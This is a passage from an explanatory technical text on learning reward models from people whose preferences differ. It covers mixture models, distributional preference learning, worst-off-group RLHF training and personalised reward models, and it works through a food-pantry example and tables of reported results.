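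A single model fitted to all six has weights of (1.19, 0.69). When one pantry is a mile nearer and the other has a poverty rate ten points higher, the single model predicts that the nearer pantry will be chosen 62% of the time, and the mixture predicts 61%. When the gaps are three miles and 30 points, the single model predicts 82% but the mixture predicts only 66%, because group 2 almost never picks the nearer pantry.

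Neither step can make the recorded answers less probable, so the procedure always settles. But it can settle on a poor grouping, so it's worth running from several starting points. Chakraborty and colleagues place each person wholly in one group. A softer version splits people whose group is uncertain between groups in proportion to the probabilities. In the first round, volunteer 2 would count 72% towards group 1 and 28% towards group 2.

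One could instead fit each person's θ first and then group similar vectors, but when people answer few questions, the groups partly reflect estimation errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) refines the groups and their reward models together, which produced more compact and better separated groups than fitting a network to each user first. Fitting a mixture doesn't strictly require a record of who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues describe earlier work that recovered separate raters from comparisons without rater labels, but only on synthetic data and with the number of raters known in advance.

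### How many groups

Adding a group never worsens the best achievable fit to the training answers, so that fit can't determine the number of groups, K. Researchers often use the silhouette score instead. If a is a person's average distance to the other members of her group and b is her average distance to members of the nearest other group, her score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A score near 1 means she is much closer to her own group than to any other, and a score near 0 means she is about equally close to two groups.

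*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tried two to six groups and chose three, with an average silhouette score of 0.199. It attributes the low score to groups that differ in style rather than meaning. The score can be used to compare two groups with three, but it is undefined for one group, so it cannot show that there are no separate groups.

Using too many groups can leave each one with too little data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tried between 1 and 50 groups on MovieLens film ratings. The silhouette score was best with 20 groups, and the disparity between groups rose again from 30 upwards, probably because of this lack of data.

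A summary with too few groups hides small minorities. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped people by which measures they wanted a job-matching system to do well on, and found five groups of 377, 368, 41, 29 and 22. With only two groups (K = 2), the 92 people in the three small groups would have to join the large ones. If all 41 members of the third group joined the first, they would move its average less than a tenth of the way towards their own.

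Testing on held-out answers doesn't protect small groups of users. Suppose adding a group to the model raises accuracy from 50% to 80% for 3% of users and doesn't change it for the rest. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.9 points, which a designer could easily mistake for chance. Measuring accuracy for the worst-served users at each number of groups, K, would make the gain visible.

The benefit of using several models also depends on how varied the annotators are. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested reward models on simulated robot control, keeping the number of comparisons fixed while increasing the number of annotators. With 10 annotators, a model that combines several expert networks did about as well as a single-encoder model, but with 100 it did much better.

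*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people's preferences may be too fluid to sort people into stable groups. Without assigning anyone to a reward function, it fits a small set of them so that the share of functions that prefer one response to another matches the share of people who do. In *MiCRo* (2025), the shares π<sub>k</sub> depend on the prompt, so a reward function can have more weight on some topics than on others.

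### A spread of scores for each alternative

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, needs neither groups nor a record of who answered. It predicts a distribution of scores for each alternative instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). If an annotator chooses a over b, her answer adds

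$$-\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

to the loss. This is the probit model with a separate amount of noise for each alternative. An alternative gets a wide distribution if it often loses to poor alternatives and often beats excellent ones. The second version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can show two peaks where opinion is divided.

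Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an alternative below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people value an alternative at twice its number and half at zero. An ordinary pooled model follows the Borda count, which ranks alternative 0.9 the same as alternative 0.4, although their average values are 0.9 and 0.4. The distributional models gave wide distributions to the alternatives above 0.8, where people disagree.

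For a whole dataset, they measure the share of the variation in scores that the alternatives themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(a)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(a)\big)+\mathrm{mean}\big(\sigma(a)^2\big)}.$$

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the normal version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop indicates that the combined data contain conflicting standards, even though the model never learns which standard applied to which comparison.

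A designer can use the spread to choose cautiously, for instance by ranking responses on the 1st percentile of their scores rather than the mean. The table extends the earlier jailbreak test, and all its models were trained on both halves of the data.

| Model and ranking | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
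| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several-scores version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several-scores version, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one, so the improvement comes entirely from the cautious rule. That rule suits this case because a harmful answer that some annotators rate very low should lose, but it would also reject any response that a small minority strongly dislikes.

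### What the spread leaves out

A wide distribution shows that scores vary, but not who disagrees. On HH-RLHF, the variation comes largely from two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. A wide distribution could also come from one person who answers differently on different days.

The method also can't detect whether the people who like one alternative are the same people who like another. Suppose that half the voters score pantry E at +2 and the other half score it at −2, and that scores for pantry F are split the same way. In one population, the voters who like E also like F, while in a second population they dislike F. Both populations split evenly between E and F, and between either pantry and a third one that everybody scores at zero, so the fitted distributions are the same. But if the charity sends one delivery to each pantry, half the voters in the first population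 get what they want twice and the rest never do, while everyone in the second population gets it once.

What is missing is the covariance. The variance of the difference between two scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u_a-u_b) = \sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u_a,u_b),$$

and the loss above leaves out the last term. This causes trouble with near-copies. If people disagree sharply about a response but all prefer a version with one typing error fixed, the two scores rise and fall together, and the corrected version should win almost every time. With separate spreads of 2 and a difference in means of 0.1, the model predicts that it wins 51% of the time. A mixture avoids this error because each group scores both versions with the same θ<sub>k</sub>.

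### Training for the worst-off group

Once there are several reward models, someone has to decide what a language model should do with them. Chakraborty and colleagues train it for whichever group fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π is here the language model's policy, r<sub>k</sub> is group k's reward model, and the last term penalises departures from the starting model. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise it. The sizes of the groups play no part in the objective.

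The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the worst-off-group objective produced reviews that were positive and short. This shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would make little difference to the majority. The experiment doesn't test a real conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short.

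The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and users simulated by GPT-4. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
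| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority by only two to one, the pooled model predicts the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. The alternating procedure with K = 2 sorted all 60 training users correctly after four rounds. Judging by each group's preferences, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's in three simulated populations, and the next table shows how often it chose the trained model's. Each cell gives the rates for both groups, and the second group is the minority at 10:1.

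| Population | Worst-off-group training | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The worst-off-group models appear to come from evenly mixed users, so comparing them with the 1:1 models is fairer than comparing them with the 10:1 models. The second group gains 2 to 8 points over the 1:1 models, while the minority gains 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 models. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

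Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with different proportions and found that the minority needed a share of about 20% before worst-off-group training brought it near parity with the majority. The training objective doesn't depend on group size, but the accuracy of each group's reward model does. The bound on the error of a group's weights shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of comparisons, so a group with a tenth of the data has a bound about three times as large. Training then optimizes for a poor estimate of what the minority wants. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by learning features from everyone and only a few coefficients from each group, which raised win rates by up to 20%.

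### A separate answer for each user

A chatbot can give different users different answers. If it knows a user's group, or has a personal reward model for her, it can choose the response she would score highest. In principle this removes the conflict between groups, but there is still less data from a small group.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared a pooled Bradley–Terry model with several personalised ones on two benchmarks, PersonalLLM and DSP. Its accuracy figures imply that the minority makes up 15% of the test data in both.

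| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL (the variational method mentioned earlier), GPO and P-RLHF all adapt to the individual user. On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO did worse for the minority than the pooled model did. On DSP, they were wrong about two thirds of the minority's choices, as the pooled model was, so they were mostly predicting the majority's taste for everyone.

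PAFO first trains a specialist reward model for each group. It then trains one common model to reproduce the score differences that each user's group specialist gives. Training requires group labels, but the finished model uses only the user's identity and history. Compared with the pooled model, it raises accuracy for the minority by 18 and 43 points and barely lowers it for the majority. Giving the minority's answers more weight achieves most of the minority's gain, though on DSP it lowers the majority's accuracy by over two points. Clean group labels are also much harder to get from real people than from PersonalLLM's simulated users.

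A system also has to find out which group a new user belongs to. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) shows that if a minority is small enough, the best policy on average is not to ask. Suppose 5% of users want a different kind of answer, and one question identifies a user's group correctly 90% of the time. Someone who gives the minority's reply still has only a 32% chance of belonging to the minority, so the system would give that user the majority's answer anyway. After two such replies, the chance is 81%. But asking everyone two questions improves the answer for only 4% of users, worsens it for 1%, and takes everyone's time. With a settings menu, users in the minority could identify themselves, and the system wouldn't have to question everyone else.

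Better predictions of a user's preferences may not lead to better answers. In *Personalized RewardBench*, user profiles improved prediction accuracy in 12 of 15 tests with one base model, by at most 7.4 points. But *PEBS* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the accuracy of personalised reward models correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the language models that used them (rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31).

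### When one decision binds everyone

Separate answers don't help when one donation must go to one pantry. They also don't help when a chatbot responds to a dangerous request, because the response could harm people other than the user. The table below shows how the six volunteers' mixture scores the four pantries from the first section. The last two columns rescale each group's scores so that its worst pantry gets 0 and its best gets 1.

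| Pantry | Group 1 (two thirds) | Group 2 (one third) | Group 1, rescaled | Group 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.7 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −7.2 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| C | −12.9 | 6.3 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| D | −18.7 | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |

A has the highest mean score. Applying this rule requires only the average weight vector, (1.36, 0.87), not the mixture. Majority voting and the Borda count also choose A.

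With the original scores, the worst-off-group rule also chooses A. Group 1, the larger group, has the lower score for every pantry, so the rule treats it as the worst off and chooses its favourite. But the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, and adding 20 to all of group 1's scores makes the rule choose C. With the rescaled scores, it chooses B.

The charity can therefore fit the mixture perfectly and still have to choose between A, B and C. The mixture shows that group 2 ranks A last and that nobody ranks B last, which a single weight vector would not show. Whether these facts justify overruling two thirds of the volunteers is a question about fairness that more comparisons between pantries won't settle.
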